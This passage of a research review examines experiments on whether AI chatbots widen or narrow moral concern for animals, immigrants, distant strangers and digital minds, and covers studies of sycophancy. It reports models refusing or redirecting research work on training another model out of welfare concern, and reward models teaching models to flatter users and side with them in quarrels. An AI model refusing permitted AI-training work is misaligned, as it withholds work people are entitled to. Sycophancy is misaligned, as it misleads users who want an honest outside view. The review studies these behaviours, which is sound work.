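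Mediation analysis can't prove this, however. Participants revised all their answers in one sitting, so someone who decided to raise their harm rating may have raised their suffering rating to match. A better test would randomly assign some people to hear only the argument that a simulation could feel pain, and others only the argument that pain counts equally wherever it occurs.

A more serious problem is how the survey collected the final answers. After GPT-4o had pressed for one conclusion over four rounds, participants saw their old ratings and were invited to change them, so anyone who wanted to be agreeable knew which way to move the slider. The comparison with people who had discussed the other being can do little to rule this out, because those people had no particular reason to think that anyone wanted this rating to rise. The antisemitism experiment by Rabb and colleagues had a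 better control, a message that revealed the study's purpose without offering any argument. The survey's researchers concede that guessing what was wanted probably explains some or much of the change. The ratings also all come from a single session.

The scale is also ambiguous because it measures harm relative to harming a human. A participant who came to think that harming humans matters less would have given the same higher rating as one who came to care more about chimpanzees. It seems unlikely that many people reacted in the first way, but the survey would not have detected it.

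### Meat eaters and a talking horse

Chimpanzees are an easy case in another respect, since hardly anyone in the United States has to give anything up to care about them. Caring about pigs and chickens can mean giving up meat. In *Changes in attitudes toward meat consumption* (Karakaş and Jaeger, 2025), 101 people talked briefly with ChatGPT-4o about eating meat. Afterwards, they were less committed to eating meat and less convinced that doing so is necessary or natural, but no less convinced that it is normal or nice.

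This is roughly what one would expect if the conversation worked by supplying information. A chatbot can answer the claim that meat is necessary with facts about nutrition, and the claim that eating it is natural is at least partly factual. But eating meat is normal in most places, and arguments are unlikely to make people enjoy the taste less.

None of the four beliefs is about the animals. In their 2024 working paper, Karakaş and Jaeger mention the environment, health and animal welfare as reasons institutions want people to eat less meat. Someone who learned from ChatGPT that lentils contain plenty of protein could feel less committed to meat without caring any more about pigs. The study therefore provides little evidence about the moral circle, although it does show a change in a belief that helps people keep farmed animals outside it.

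The study also had no comparison group, so the change could have come from participants answering questions about meat twice or realising what the study was about, rather than from anything ChatGPT wrote. Karakaş and Jaeger reasonably present it as a proof of concept.

They also did not measure what anyone ate. In randomized trials of other approaches, no persuasive message has yet reliably reduced people's overall consumption of animal products, so there is little reason to assume that diets would change. Cutting down on red meat seems easier, but a person who replaces beef with chicken will probably cause more animals to live on factory farms, because one cow yields as much meat as many chickens.

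*Wild Narratives* (Li, Patwari and Lee, 2024) reports an earlier experiment with a chatbot that presented itself as a horse. In a story modelled on *Black Beauty*, the chatbot described learning to wear a saddle and bit, and asked users to imagine "a piece of hard steel shoved inside your mouth". The researchers randomly assigned 240 participants to eight versions, which differed in whether the chatbot expressed emotions, used emojis and had an animal identity. Emotional language increased empathy, while emojis reduced it. People who saw the chatbot as more animal-like also had more positive attitudes and were more willing to help.

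The study compared different designs of a horse chatbot, so it is better evidence about how to write such a chatbot than about whether animal chatbots change people who would otherwise ignore horses. The team chose a horse as a middle case between dogs, which people already like, and insects, which they mostly don't, so a bee would have been a harder test.

The accuracy problem from the experiments on political parties is also worse here. Lira Luttges and colleagues could check their Republican chatbot against a survey of Republicans, but researchers can't survey horses. Li and colleagues themselves cite the danger of "false empathy", as when zoo visitors in winter assume that the animals feel as cold as they do. An AI that speaks as a horse in fluent English might teach people something true about bits and bridles, or mostly lead them to imagine a human in a horse's body.

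### Real money for children

Charitable donations are a measure of concern that costs people money. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared Claude Opus 4.6 with 18 professional canvassers from a British firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. Participants exchanged messages with Claude or a canvasser for about ten minutes, without being told which. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic. Everyone could then give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children.

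People who had talked with a canvasser gave 6.6 pence more on average than the control group, and people who had talked with Claude gave 21.3 pence more. The 14.7 pence difference between them is very unlikely to be due to chance (95% confidence interval 11.3 to 18.1). People who had talked with Claude were more likely to give something, and those who gave also gave more.

The canvassers may have been at a disadvantage because they had to type, and experienced canvassers might do better on a doorstep. In a related experiment on British policy issues, the same team found that AI beat elite debaters who had received coaching when it could send long messages almost instantly, but had no advantage when the team limited it to the length and speed of human messages. Nobody ran that check for donations.

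The donors would almost certainly never meet the children they were helping, but it is less clear whether those children were distant strangers. Save the Children works in Britain as well as abroad, and we can't tell from a 40 pence donation whether the donor was picturing a child in Leeds or in Sudan. Very few people exclude children in need from their concern, too. A good test of concern for distant strangers would let participants divide the money between a local charity and a foreign one, and measure whether the conversation changed the split.

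A larger donation doesn't have to mean more concern. In Hackenburg and colleagues' study, Claude had instructions to give concrete facts about what individual donations achieve. Suppose a woman has always cared about hungry children but assumed that small gifts disappear into overheads. If Claude convinces her that 50 pence pays for something useful, she may give it and the children will be better off, but her moral circle will not have grown. The researchers set out to measure persuasion and did not measure moral concern.

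The effect did not last. About four and a half months later, the team gave participants another £1 and the same choice. By then neither Claude nor the canvassers had a detectable effect, and the difference between them was 1.4 pence, which could easily be chance. This hardly matters to a charity, which keeps the first donation, but it suggests that the conversation did not give people a lasting sense that these children counted for more.

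### What models say about animals by default

In most of these experiments, someone decided in advance what the AI would argue for. A person who asks a chatbot how to roast a leg of lamb gets the model's default answer. If that answer leaves out the lamb's welfare, everyday use could reinforce people's existing habits, even though a specially instructed model can weaken them.

Jotautaitė, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models exhibit speciesist bias against animals*, tested how models judge ordinary remarks about using animals. Their test set, SpeciesismBench, contains 1,009 remarks, such as one praising a pigskin jacket and one calling goose liver a delicacy. Eighteen models classified each remark as speciesist (discriminating on the basis of species) or not, and as morally wrong or acceptable. On average, the models classified 86% of the remarks as speciesist but only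 37% as morally wrong.

Every remark in the benchmark is speciesist by the team's definition, so a model that called everything speciesist would score 100%. The 86% score therefore shows that models will use the label, but not that they can distinguish speciesist remarks from harmless ones.

The 37% is more informative, but it can't be read like a maths score, because many thoughtful people think wearing leather is acceptable. The remarks are also in the first person ("I love my new leather jacket"), so some models may have been less likely to tell a user that they had done something wrong. The team acknowledges this and suggests testing impersonal versions.

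The models' judgments about different uses of animals closely follow Western custom. They judged 54% of the remarks about fur wrong, 50% of those about laboratory testing, 37% of those about hunting and 32% of those about food. In a separate task, the team asked models to continue statements about killing, processing or eating various animals. The models went along with the statement 55% of the time when the animal was a pig, cow or chicken, and objected 79% of the time when it was a cat, dog or dolphin. They also used euphemisms in 67% of the responses about farmed animals, compared with 13% for the others. No obvious difference between pigs and dogs justifies such a gap.

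On some measures, though, the models were less speciesist than people. Jotautaitė and colleagues gave them a questionnaire scored out of 7, with higher scores meaning more speciesism. The models scored between 1.8 and 3.3, while American adults average about 3.6. But in dilemmas about a sinking boat, the models nearly always saved one human rather than a hundred dogs or pigs, favoring humans much more strongly than either adults or children did.

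A third set of dilemmas may explain the contradiction. A human and a chimpanzee, described as having various levels of mental capacity, both needed treatment for a disease. When their capacities were equal, every model was indifferent between them, whereas people chose the human. When the chimpanzee had greater capacities, six of the eight models chose the chimpanzee. The models seem to rank individuals more by mental capacity than by species, and to put humans first in the boat because humans usually have greater capacities. The team treats this explanation as provisional because mentioning capacities in the question may have prompted the models to rely on them.

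If the explanation is right, AI could widen concern for some beings and narrow it for others. When both patients were human, nearly all the models strongly favoured the one with greater mental capacities, while people favoured that patient only weakly. A user who adopted this way of thinking might come to care more about chimpanzees and less about people with severe intellectual disabilities.

### Are newer models better?

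Jotautaitė and colleagues found no steady improvement from one model to the next. Successive Gemini models judged 50%, 37% and then 33% of the remarks to be wrong, while three Claude models judged 31%, 20% and 24% to be wrong. All of these models are now well out of date.

An essay in Nautilus, a science magazine, is more optimistic. In October 2023 its authors asked models to analyse the ethics of a story in which a farmer poisons a neighbour's fish farm. GPT-4 discussed the harm to the neighbour and usually ignored the fish. When they asked ChatGPT again in November 2025, it listed the suffering and death of the fish among the issues. They also asked GPT-5.1 at least ten times for the world's ten most pressing ethical problems. It included animal welfare about six times in ten, though never in the top three. GPT-5.1 would still readily supply recipes for cooking any animal except cats and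 dogs.

The essay's informal checks used a few prompts, and they don't really conflict with SpeciesismBench. A model can list fish suffering as one consideration among several and still conclude that fish farming is fine. The essay's prompts also asked about ethics, while most people planning dinner don't ask about it.

Luong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Hold Their Values?*, tested whether models raise animal welfare when the user doesn't ask about it. Their 1,088 test conversations begin with a practical question in which an animal has something at stake, such as whether a citrus-spray bark collar is worth the extra money. The first score, from 0 to 1, reflects whether the model brings up the animal's welfare where this is appropriate, so lecturing users where it isn't would not score well. Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 0.58, GPT-5.5 averaged 0.50, and the other five models averaged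 between 0.37 and 0.48. For sardines, the average across all models was 0.10.

Later in the conversations, the models were asked directly for their views and then challenged on them. They defended companion animals best (0.60 out of 1), then wild animals (0.52), farmed animals (0.46) and invertebrates (0.40). People rank these animals in much the same order. The exact scores deserve some scepticism, because other models did the scoring and were noticeably more generous than the human experts, who agreed poorly with one another. Another Claude model wrote the opening questions, which may have inflated Claude's scores.

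Faunalytics' *CompassionBench* summary similarly reports that models often don't consider animal suffering unless the user mentions it. Almost all of them also struggled when animal welfare conflicted with cultural or religious sensitivities. These cases are hard for a model that is supposed to respect both outgroups and animals, and a low score on them may sometimes reflect reasonable tact.

Two further tests had models act instead of talk. In *Your AI Travel Agent Would Book You a Bullfight*, Brazilek, Christoph and colleagues (2026) gave ten models tools to book outings for travellers. A traveller might ask for an authentic cultural spectacle in Seville, where the options included a bullfight and a flamenco show. Choosing at random would have avoided animal exploitation 65% of the time. Claude Opus 4.8 avoided it 64.7% of the time, and the other nine models avoided it less often, with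 GPT-5.5 at 19%.

The team deliberately made the harmful option the best match for each request, so a model that chose only by how well an option matched the request would score far below 65%. The results therefore don't show that the models preferred cruelty. In the second condition, the instructions described the travel company as one that favours outings good for "the people, animals, and places" involved. Every model improved, by 17 to 77 percentage points, and Claude Opus 4.8 reached 94%. The models could recognise the problem, but mostly didn't act on it until the company's branding gave them a reason to.

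The same thing happened more starkly on a simulated farm. *HarvestBench* (Brazilek, Tidmarsh and colleagues, September 2026) had nine models drive tractors to harvest corn. When an animal blocked the way, the model could drive over it without penalty or go around it, which usually used a little extra fuel. One version of the instructions said that the crew's score would depend partly on its morality, without explaining what that meant, and the other didn't mention morality.

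| Share of animals driven over | Morality mentioned | Morality not mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.4% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.9% | 84.6% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2.4% | 100% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.5% | 98.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 38.7% | 100% |
| GPT-4o mini | 98.8% | 98.8% |

Clumsiness can't explain these numbers, since the models almost never hit rocks, which would have damaged the tractor. Claude Haiku 4.5 reasoned in the version that mentioned morality that a pig is a living creature and that a moral agent would avoid it, but in the other version that a pig is "just an obstacle that gets flattened for free". Even when morality was part of the score, the effect was fragile. Claude Sonnet 5 drove over about 3% of the animals, but 18% when the instructions also included four lines about how the tractor works.

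All nine models drove over wild animals more often than farmed ones. This may not contradict the earlier finding that models give less weight to farmed animals, because the two studies made different comparisons. Jotautaitė and colleagues compared pigs with dogs and dolphins, whereas this team compared pigs with boars, on a farm where the pigs presumably belonged to somebody. The team suspects that the models were partly protecting property, which would mean that some of their apparent concern for pigs was concern for the farmer.

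Compassion Aligned Machine Learning, a group that wants AI to be more considerate towards animals, took part in the travel, farm and bark-collar tests. In the travel and farm tests, a program counted the models' choices, which left little room for bias in the scoring but more in the design of the scenarios. A farm game is also very different from a conversation about dinner. In all three tests, as in ordinary use, whether the user or the company mentions animals strongly influences whether the model considers them.

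None of these tests included a human user, so they show what people are likely to hear from models but not what those people come to believe. The evidence on shared advice bears on how far users adopt a model's default view.

### How models treat other AI systems

There is much less evidence on how models treat digital minds. *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) tested whether models show concern for other models when helping with research on them. Claude raised concerns about the other model's welfare in 45% of cases and took protective action, such as refusing or redirecting the work, in 56%. GPT raised concerns in 21% and took protective action in 36%. Gemini showed essentially no concern.

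One task was to train a model to give positive reports about its own welfare, which could hide distress if the model were capable of any. Claude never did it and almost always suggested a different design. GPT complied 98% of the time, and Gemini and Grok always did. Claude also showed modestly more regard for another Claude than for models from other companies, which resembles people's tendency to favour their own group.

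Nobody knows whether current models have any welfare to protect, so it isn't obvious which of these responses is better. The responses also don't show how each model would answer a person who asked whether digital minds matter. But the companies' models differ far more here than they do about pigs. If their answers to users differ as much, two people who ask different chatbots the same question could come away with very different ideas about whether an AI belongs in the moral circle.

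## Can the same systems be used to narrow concern?

The same systems can probably be used to narrow concern, but researchers have rarely tested this on concern for a group. In the experiments about immigrants, Jews and chimpanzees, they told the AI to argue in the group's favor. If a chatbot told to argue against a group were just as persuasive, then whether directed persuasion widened or narrowed concern would depend on who controlled it. If it were much less persuasive, that would be a reason for optimism.

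### One chatbot for "us" and another for "them"

Jeboda and colleagues tried both to widen and to narrow concern for the same outgroup. They were testing a theory that people treat outsiders better once they see them as part of a larger "we". Non-Latine White US adults had five rounds of conversation with GPT-4o, which argued for one of three views of Latine immigrants: that they share an identity with other Americans, that they have a dual identity as both Latine and American, or that they are separate, with conflicting values and a language barrier. A fourth group answered the same opening question about immigration but then talked about technology.

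The 658 people in the analysis then rated statements such as "I see immigrants from Latin America as a separate group from Americans". They also rated how likely they were to act on immigrants' behalf, for instance by petitioning, and could leave an email address for up to three organisations that help immigrants.

| Conversation | Sees immigrants as separate | Cohen's d against technology | Willingness to act (1 to 7) | Email sign-ups (0 to 3) |
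|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technology | 3.40 | | 3.45 | 0.27 |
| Common identity | 2.90 | −0.32 | 3.85 | 0.30 |
| Dual identity | 2.94 | −0.29 | 3.54 | 0.31 |
| Separate identity | 3.34 | −0.04 | 3.51 | 0.17 |

Both inclusive chatbots made people less likely to see immigrants as a separate group, while the divisive one had no detectable effect. Jeboda and colleagues conclude that a single conversation seems better at weakening group boundaries than at creating them, perhaps because people discount openly adversarial messages. They add that longer or more sophisticated attempts at division might work.

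The inclusive conversations had little effect on what people did or intended to do. None of the chatbots detectably changed email sign-ups, but so few people signed up that the experiment could have missed a modest effect. Willingness to give money or goods didn't change either. Willingness to act was higher after the common-identity chat (d = 0.24), but the overall test across the four groups was not significant, so this may be a chance result. The largest difference in sign-ups was a drop after the divisive chat, from 0.27 to 0.17, which could easily be chance too but doesn't support the idea that the divisive chatbot was harmless.

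### Is the asymmetry real?

The first of several reasons to doubt it is that the groups lost very different shares of their participants. After the chat, the team asked participants what the chatbot had mostly talked about, planning to exclude anyone who answered wrongly. In the technology group 2% answered wrongly, as did 8.2% of the separate-identity group, 25.4% of the dual-identity group and 65.2% of the common-identity group. The team then also accepted "dual identity" as an answer from the common-identity group, which reduced its exclusions to 34.8%. Two coders who didn't know the assigned conditions recognised the intended theme in 97.6% of the common-identity conversations, so the wrong answers did not come from the chatbot straying from its theme.

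Like dropout in the experiments on transgender rights, these exclusions may have removed more people unfriendly to immigrants from one group than from another. A man who sees immigrants as outsiders might spend five rounds telling the common-identity chatbot so. He may well remember the conversation as being about differences, and the team would then exclude him. If he had talked about technology instead, he would have remembered the topic correctly and stayed in the study.

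The published percentages imply that about 200 people started in each group and that the team removed about 70 from the common-identity group. If the conversation had no effect, all 200 would have averaged about 3.40, like the technology group. By a rough calculation, the 70 people removed would then need to have averaged about 4.3 for the remaining 132 to average 2.90. That is 1.4 points, or about 0.9 standard deviations, higher than the average of those who stayed. Exclusions would need to be very selective to explain the whole effect, but they could explain a good part of it.

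The team also ran the analysis under the original rule and found much the same effects on how people classified immigrants. But that rule removes even more of the common-identity group, which makes this problem worse. An analysis of everyone who finished a conversation would be more informative.

The paper also says the statements about identity used a scale from 1 to 5, but it reports an average of 5.23 for one of the measures, which is impossible on that scale. The scale probably went up to 7. The error wouldn't affect d, which doesn't depend on the units, but it makes the raw averages harder to interpret.

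Even if the exclusions did not distort the result, a null result would not show that people resist exclusionary arguments. The 95% confidence interval for the divisive chatbot runs from a fall of 0.37 points to a rise of 0.26. A rise of 0.26 would be about 0.17 standard deviations, which is more than the 0.12 by which AI deep canvassing reduced prejudice, so the experiment could have missed a divisive effect as large as the deep canvassing effect. The interval for the common-identity chatbot runs from a fall of 0.85 to a fall of 0.16. Both results are consistent with each chatbot shifting people by 0.2 points in its own direction.

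The divisive chatbot may also have made a weak case. The team compared the wording of the conversations with a description of each theme and found that the shared American identity was about as prominent in the separate-identity chats as in the common-identity ones. The chatbot seems to have kept bringing up what the two groups have in common while arguing that they were different. Its instructions also favoured reasoned argument over emotional appeals, whereas real campaigns against immigrants often rely on fear. The experiment took place during a period of intense political rhetoric against Latine immigration, so many participants had probably already heard stronger versions of its argument.

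Finally, seeing a group as separate doesn't necessarily mean caring less about it. Someone can see Mexicans as a distinct people and still think their suffering counts as much as anyone's. The dual-identity chatbot even encouraged people to value the difference.

### Most tests argue only one side

Two studies of the political dangers of persuasive AI show how one-sided the testing has been. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) reports an experiment in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet argued for immigration. On immigration, *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) instructed models to argue that illegal immigrants should qualify for cheaper in-state college tuition. Researchers may have good ethical reasons not to test arguments against immigration, since a successful experiment would leave people more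 hostile to immigrants. But as a result, the published successes mostly involve widening concern.

*Interactions with large language models increase support for refugees* (Bashardoust, Bykanova and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of several chatbots in Britain and Kenya. One chatbot corrected misconceptions about refugees, and another put the participant in a first-person story. Among 554 British participants, the story raised support for refugees by 9.7 points out of 100 compared with a neutral chat. The corrections raised it by 1.1 points, which could be chance. Among 250 participants in Kenya, the story raised support by 12.6 points and the corrections by 6.9. A later British study with a two-week follow-up found weaker effects that were not statistically significant.

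Participants in the first two studies became more willing to help refugees, but their general perceptions of refugees, such as how threatening they seemed, did not change detectably. An exclusionary chatbot might also be able to change people's willingness to help without changing those perceptions. It could ask someone to imagine being a tenant who can't find a flat after refugees move into the area, and reduce their willingness to help without making any false claim about refugees. Nobody tested this in these studies, and it might fail because stories may work mainly by making a distant group's suffering vivid, which is hard to do in reverse.

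### Conspiracy theories in both directions

On other subjects, AI can persuade people in either direction. In an experiment before the 2024 US election, researchers randomly assigned voters to a chatbot that promoted either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *Can chatting with an AI bot shift our political beliefs*, the pro-Harris chatbot moved Trump supporters almost four points toward Harris, and the pro-Trump one moved Harris supporters more than two points toward Trump. Candidate preference does not measure moral concern, but it can be just as closely tied to a person's identity.

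The most thorough comparison concerns factual beliefs. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 US adults each name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then discuss it with a model instructed to argue either for or against it. The table gives the average change in belief on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Model | Rise when promoting | Fall when debunking |
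|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | 13.6 | 12.1 |
| GPT-4o, standard | 11.9 | 12.9 |
| GPT-4o, accuracy required | 4.6 | 11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 | 25.3 |
| Grok 4 | 20.9 | 18.5 |

Without the accuracy requirement, neither direction had a consistent advantage, even though about nine in ten of the theories in the first three experiments were false. If a model can move people about as far toward a falsehood as toward the truth, a change in someone's belief is no sign that they heard good reasons. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports an experiment in which AI persuaders did not do significantly better when arguing for true claims than for false ones. Human persuaders did, perhaps because people are bad at deliberate lying.

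In the first experiment, 16% of the people in debunking conversations moved by at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those in promoting ones, an advantage for the truth that the averages don't show. The false beliefs were also easy to undo. When a second AI conversation immediately corrected the first, belief fell to 5.8 points below where it had started. Outside an experiment, though, someone misled by a chatbot may never get a correction.

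Requiring accuracy cut the effect of promoting the theory by about two-thirds but left debunking roughly as effective as before. In about 15% of the promoting conversations, GPT-4o did not argue for the theory, and it often argued against it as it laid out the facts. When it did argue for the theory, the effect was still only 64% as large as without the requirement.

GPT-5.2 behaved this way without being told to. When instructed to promote the theory, it tried to do so in only 21% of conversations and argued against the theory in most of the others. As a result, belief in those conversations fell by an average of 14 points. Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.6 followed the same instructions in 88% to 97% of cases. All four were leading models at the time, so the difference probably came from how their developers had trained them and not from a lack of ability. Developers can evidently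 build a model that resists this kind of misuse.

Some conspiracy theories are about groups of people, so a chatbot that promoted one could encourage belief-based exclusion. Costello and colleagues didn't measure feelings toward any group, and their participants mostly discussed other subjects, such as the Kennedy assassination and the moon landing. The debunking experiment by Rabb and colleagues suggests that, for most people, the link between believing such theories and disliking the group may be weak. It reduced belief in antisemitic theories by 13 points but improved the average opinion of Jews by less than one point. Raising belief by 13 points might likewise have little effect on most people's opinion of Jews, but it could still do serious damage among a minority already inclined to hostility.

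Promoting a theory also changed what people said they would post in public much less than debunking it did. After debunking, the share of participants who said they would post in support of their theory fell by about 24 percentage points. After promotion, it rose by at most 9 points, depending on the model, and none of the increases was statistically significant. People may be wary of sharing a claim that could embarrass them. If this is also true of hostile claims about a group, some of the narrowing of concern would stay private, at least where such claims are embarrassing.

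An accuracy requirement would protect less against narrowing than these results suggest, because true statements can also mislead. When chatbots required to be accurate promoted the conspiracy theory, belief in it rose by about 5 points even in the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims. AIhub's report on the voter experiments, *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026), quotes a warning that accurate claims can mislead by omission. For example, a chatbot could correctly describe ten crimes by refugees without mentioning how many refugees committed none.

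Weight-based exclusion doesn't require false factual claims. A chatbot that argues "we should look after our own people first" is making a moral claim, so a fact-checker has nothing to mark as false. A model might refuse to make the argument for other reasons, but a rule about factual accuracy wouldn't stop it.

### Changing how people make moral judgments

Two further experiments tried to change moral judgments themselves. In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) built two chatbots on GPT-4o. One reasoned from rules (deontology), such as never intentionally harming an innocent person, and the other from outcomes (utilitarianism), favouring whatever produces the most well-being overall. In the first study, 124 people judged 20 moral dilemmas alone, discussed them with one of the chatbots a week later, and judged them alone again two weeks after that.

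Counting how often people accept harm for a greater good would not separate the two ways of thinking, because someone might accept it out of concern for the outcome or out of indifference to harm. The team therefore used ten dilemmas in which the harm brings a greater benefit and ten in which a similar harm brings too little benefit to justify it. Someone who cares only about outcomes rejects the harm in the second ten, while someone who follows the rule rejects it in all 20. In its standard form, the method calculates

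outcome score = B − A

rule score = A ÷ (1 − outcome score)

where A is the share of harms the person rejects when the benefit is greater and B is the share they reject when it is too small. For example, a woman who rejects 5 of the first ten harms and 9 of the second ten has an outcome score of 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 and a rule score of 0.5 ÷ 0.6, or about 0.83. Both scores can be high at once.

Each chatbot moved people toward the kind of moral reasoning it used. Right after the discussions, people who used the rule-based chatbot had higher rule scores than the other group (d = 0.90), and those who used the outcome-based chatbot had higher outcome scores (d = 0.98). Two weeks later, the differences had shrunk to 0.53 and 0.73. These effects are larger and longer-lasting than most of those on prejudice, but the treatment was also much more intensive, at about 49 exchanges per person. The follow-up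 used the same 20 dilemmas, so some participants may have remembered the answers they had settled on with the chatbot.

The first study had no group without a chatbot. The second, with 274 Americans, included one and confirmed that the rule-based chatbot raised rule scores (d = 0.77) and the outcome-based chatbot raised outcome scores (d = 0.67). The rule-based chatbot also lowered outcome scores (d = −0.75).

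The scores reflect how a person weighs harm against benefit, but not whose harm and benefit they count, so they don't measure the breadth of concern. Someone who counts only their compatriots and someone who counts every creature that can suffer could give identical answers to a story in which everyone is a compatriot. Changing their outcome scores would not reveal this difference and might not affect it.

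In the second study, Lyu and colleagues also asked participants about 11 proposed policies. They estimated that the rise in rule scores made people less willing to vote for all 11, but this reveals little about whether their moral circle widened or narrowed. Lower support for allowing torture in the interrogation of terrorists could mean more concern for people whom most of the public despises. The interpretation of lower support for abortion rights depends on whether one considers women or fetuses, and both sides of the debate over mandatory vaccination claim to be protecting people. The outcome-based chatbot had no detectable effect on policy views through outcome scores.

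These figures come from a mediation analysis, not a direct comparison of each group's support, so they have the same weakness as the analysis of beliefs about chimpanzees' suffering. The survey also presented every policy as new, and Lyu and colleagues suggest that the rule-based chatbot may simply have made people more cautious about change. If so, it might also have made them more eager to keep the same policies if they were already law.

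In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked 53 people in Hong Kong to rate the immorality of eight smaller, everyday wrongs from 1 to 9. After rating each of four acts, participants spent five minutes discussing it with a chatbot that tried to change their rating. The chatbot argued for leniency if the rating was above 5 and for strictness if it was below 5. After rating each of the other four acts, participants chatted about something neutral, such as cats and dogs.

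When the chatbot steered people toward strictness, their average ratings of the acts discussed rose from 3.2 to 4.4 immediately and were 4.7 two weeks later, among the 26 people who had at least one such chat and completed the follow-up. When it argued for leniency, average ratings fell from 7.5 to 7.0 and then to 6.8 among all 47 people who returned. Average ratings barely changed after the neutral chats.

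Because the direction of the change depended on the first rating, some of it could be regression to the mean, in which people who give an unusually high or low rating tend to give a less extreme one the next time. The team checked for this by looking separately at people whose ratings were high or low before the neutral chats. Their ratings did not change significantly over the five minutes, so the immediate effect of the persuasive chats looks real. But the high ratings in the neutral condition fell significantly over the following two weeks, so the evidence that the chatbot's influence lasted is weaker than the paper's title implies.

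People can judge an act more harshly without widening their concern for others. One of the eight acts was a teacher hitting a student's hand with a ruler for falling asleep. A participant who came to judge this more harshly might have started to care more about the student. Another act was a very drunk woman kissing several strangers on a bus. Judging her more harshly would not extend concern to anyone new, and might mean less sympathy for her. Participants who judged an act differently also did not consistently change how much they wanted to punish the person responsible.

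Participants found the persuasive chatbot about as likeable and convincing as the neutral one. Teng and colleagues infer that participants didn't notice its influence. They may be right, but a person can notice that a chatbot is arguing for something and still like it. To find out, the study would have needed to ask participants whether the chatbot had tried to change their minds.

In both experiments, the designers decided which way people's judgments would move. Lyu and colleagues chose a moral theory for each chatbot, and they ask who should have the authority to make that choice for systems that many people use. Teng and colleagues set the direction by whether an act's starting score was above or below 5. A student could therefore leave the laboratory more tolerant of a judge who hears a friend's case and less tolerant of a father who insists that his son become a pilot, only because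 the first act had a starting score of 6 and the second a score of 4.

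## Does AI advice reinforce what users already think?

AI advice tends to favour what the user already thinks, but it is less clear whether it pushes people further in that direction. The chatbots in the persuasion experiments were told to argue for a particular view, whereas a model without such instructions can follow the user's view. If a man complains about his neighbour, the model may tell him that his complaint is fair. If the neighbour asks it about the same quarrel, it may tell her that she did nothing wrong either. Most of the evidence is about quarrels like this one, and very little is about groups that people leave out of their moral circle.

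### Why models side with their users

Early research on sycophancy mostly checked whether models agreed with false statements. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, studied a broader form they call social sycophancy, in which a model affirms the user's actions, perspective or self-image. A reply can contradict the user and still flatter them, such as when a user writes "I think I did something wrong" and the model replies that they did what was right for them.

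Training can teach a model to agree with users without anyone intending it. Developers collect people's ratings of a model's answers and use them to train a second program, called a reward model, to predict which answers people will like. They then train the original model to give answers that the reward model scores highly. If people prefer answers that agree with them, the reward model learns to score agreement highly and the original model learns to agree. *One Bias After Another* (2026) measured how often reward models that had preferred a correct answer switched to a wrong one because the user had suggested it. Across five reward models and four sets of questions, the rate ranged from 12% to 87%.

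People seem to like agreement. Cheng and colleagues' participants rated sycophantic replies 9% to 15% higher in quality than critical ones, and were 13% more likely to say they would use the same adviser again. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 500 people tried agreeable, neutral and challenging chatbots without knowing which was which, and 54.6% most wanted to continue with the agreeable one.

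Users' appetite for agreement may have a limit. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, had people use both an ordinary chatbot and one instructed to be more supportive of the user's view. People found the more supportive chatbot less useful and less enjoyable. The team also sent the same opening messages to 102 other models from 17 companies and found no trend towards more sycophancy over time. Developers may already be supplying about as much agreement as users want.

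### Taking the user's side in a quarrel

The best-known result in Cheng and colleagues' *Science* paper is that 11 AI models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. For 3,027 general requests for advice, the figure was 48%, and human advisers affirmed the user in 39% of the replies that took a clear side. The paper's chart shows each model's difference from that 39%, so the 48% seems to mean percentage points, which would put the average model at about 87%.

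These rates leave out replies that took no clear side, which were the majority of the typical model's replies. In a preprint of the same paper, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) also calculated the rates with those replies included. Most models still affirmed users much more often than people did, but two explicitly affirmed users less often.

The team also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The community had judged every one of these posters to be in the wrong. The models sided with the user in 51% of cases when they could give only a verdict, and in 56% when they could write freely. In one case, someone had left bags of rubbish hanging on a tree because a park had no bins. The top human reply explained that visitors to such a park should take their rubbish home. GPT-4o's reply described the person's intention to clean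 up as "commendable" and the lack of bins as unfortunate.

The 51% is hard to interpret by itself, since random answers would have scored about 50%. Simanaitis (2026), in *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy*, quotes a letter to *Science* in which Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University also questions the human standard, arguing that highly rated online comments may not resemble real social life, where people flatter one another too. Cheng and colleagues replied in *Social calibration of sycophantic AI—Response* that no single standard fits every role an AI plays. They defended the comparison with uninvolved strangers because many users treat AI as a neutral outside opinion, and noted that the results held when they used the judgments of paid online workers instead.

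That is a fair answer to the question of whether AI gives people the outside view they think they are getting, but it doesn't make Reddit a moral authority. *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (2026) notes that the forum's norms don't represent all populations or cultures. If its users shared a prejudice against some group, a model could score well by reproducing it.

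One way around this problem is to tell a model the same quarrel from each side in turn. Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, did this with 1,000 quarrels and counted how often a model cleared both people of blame. DeepSeek-V4-Flash did so in 82.3% of the quarrels in the version for software developers and in 43% in the consumer chat interface. Random answers would clear both people in 25%. Some of this may not be flattery, because the models could answer only that the user was or wasn't at fault, so a model that found neither person much to blame would also clear both.

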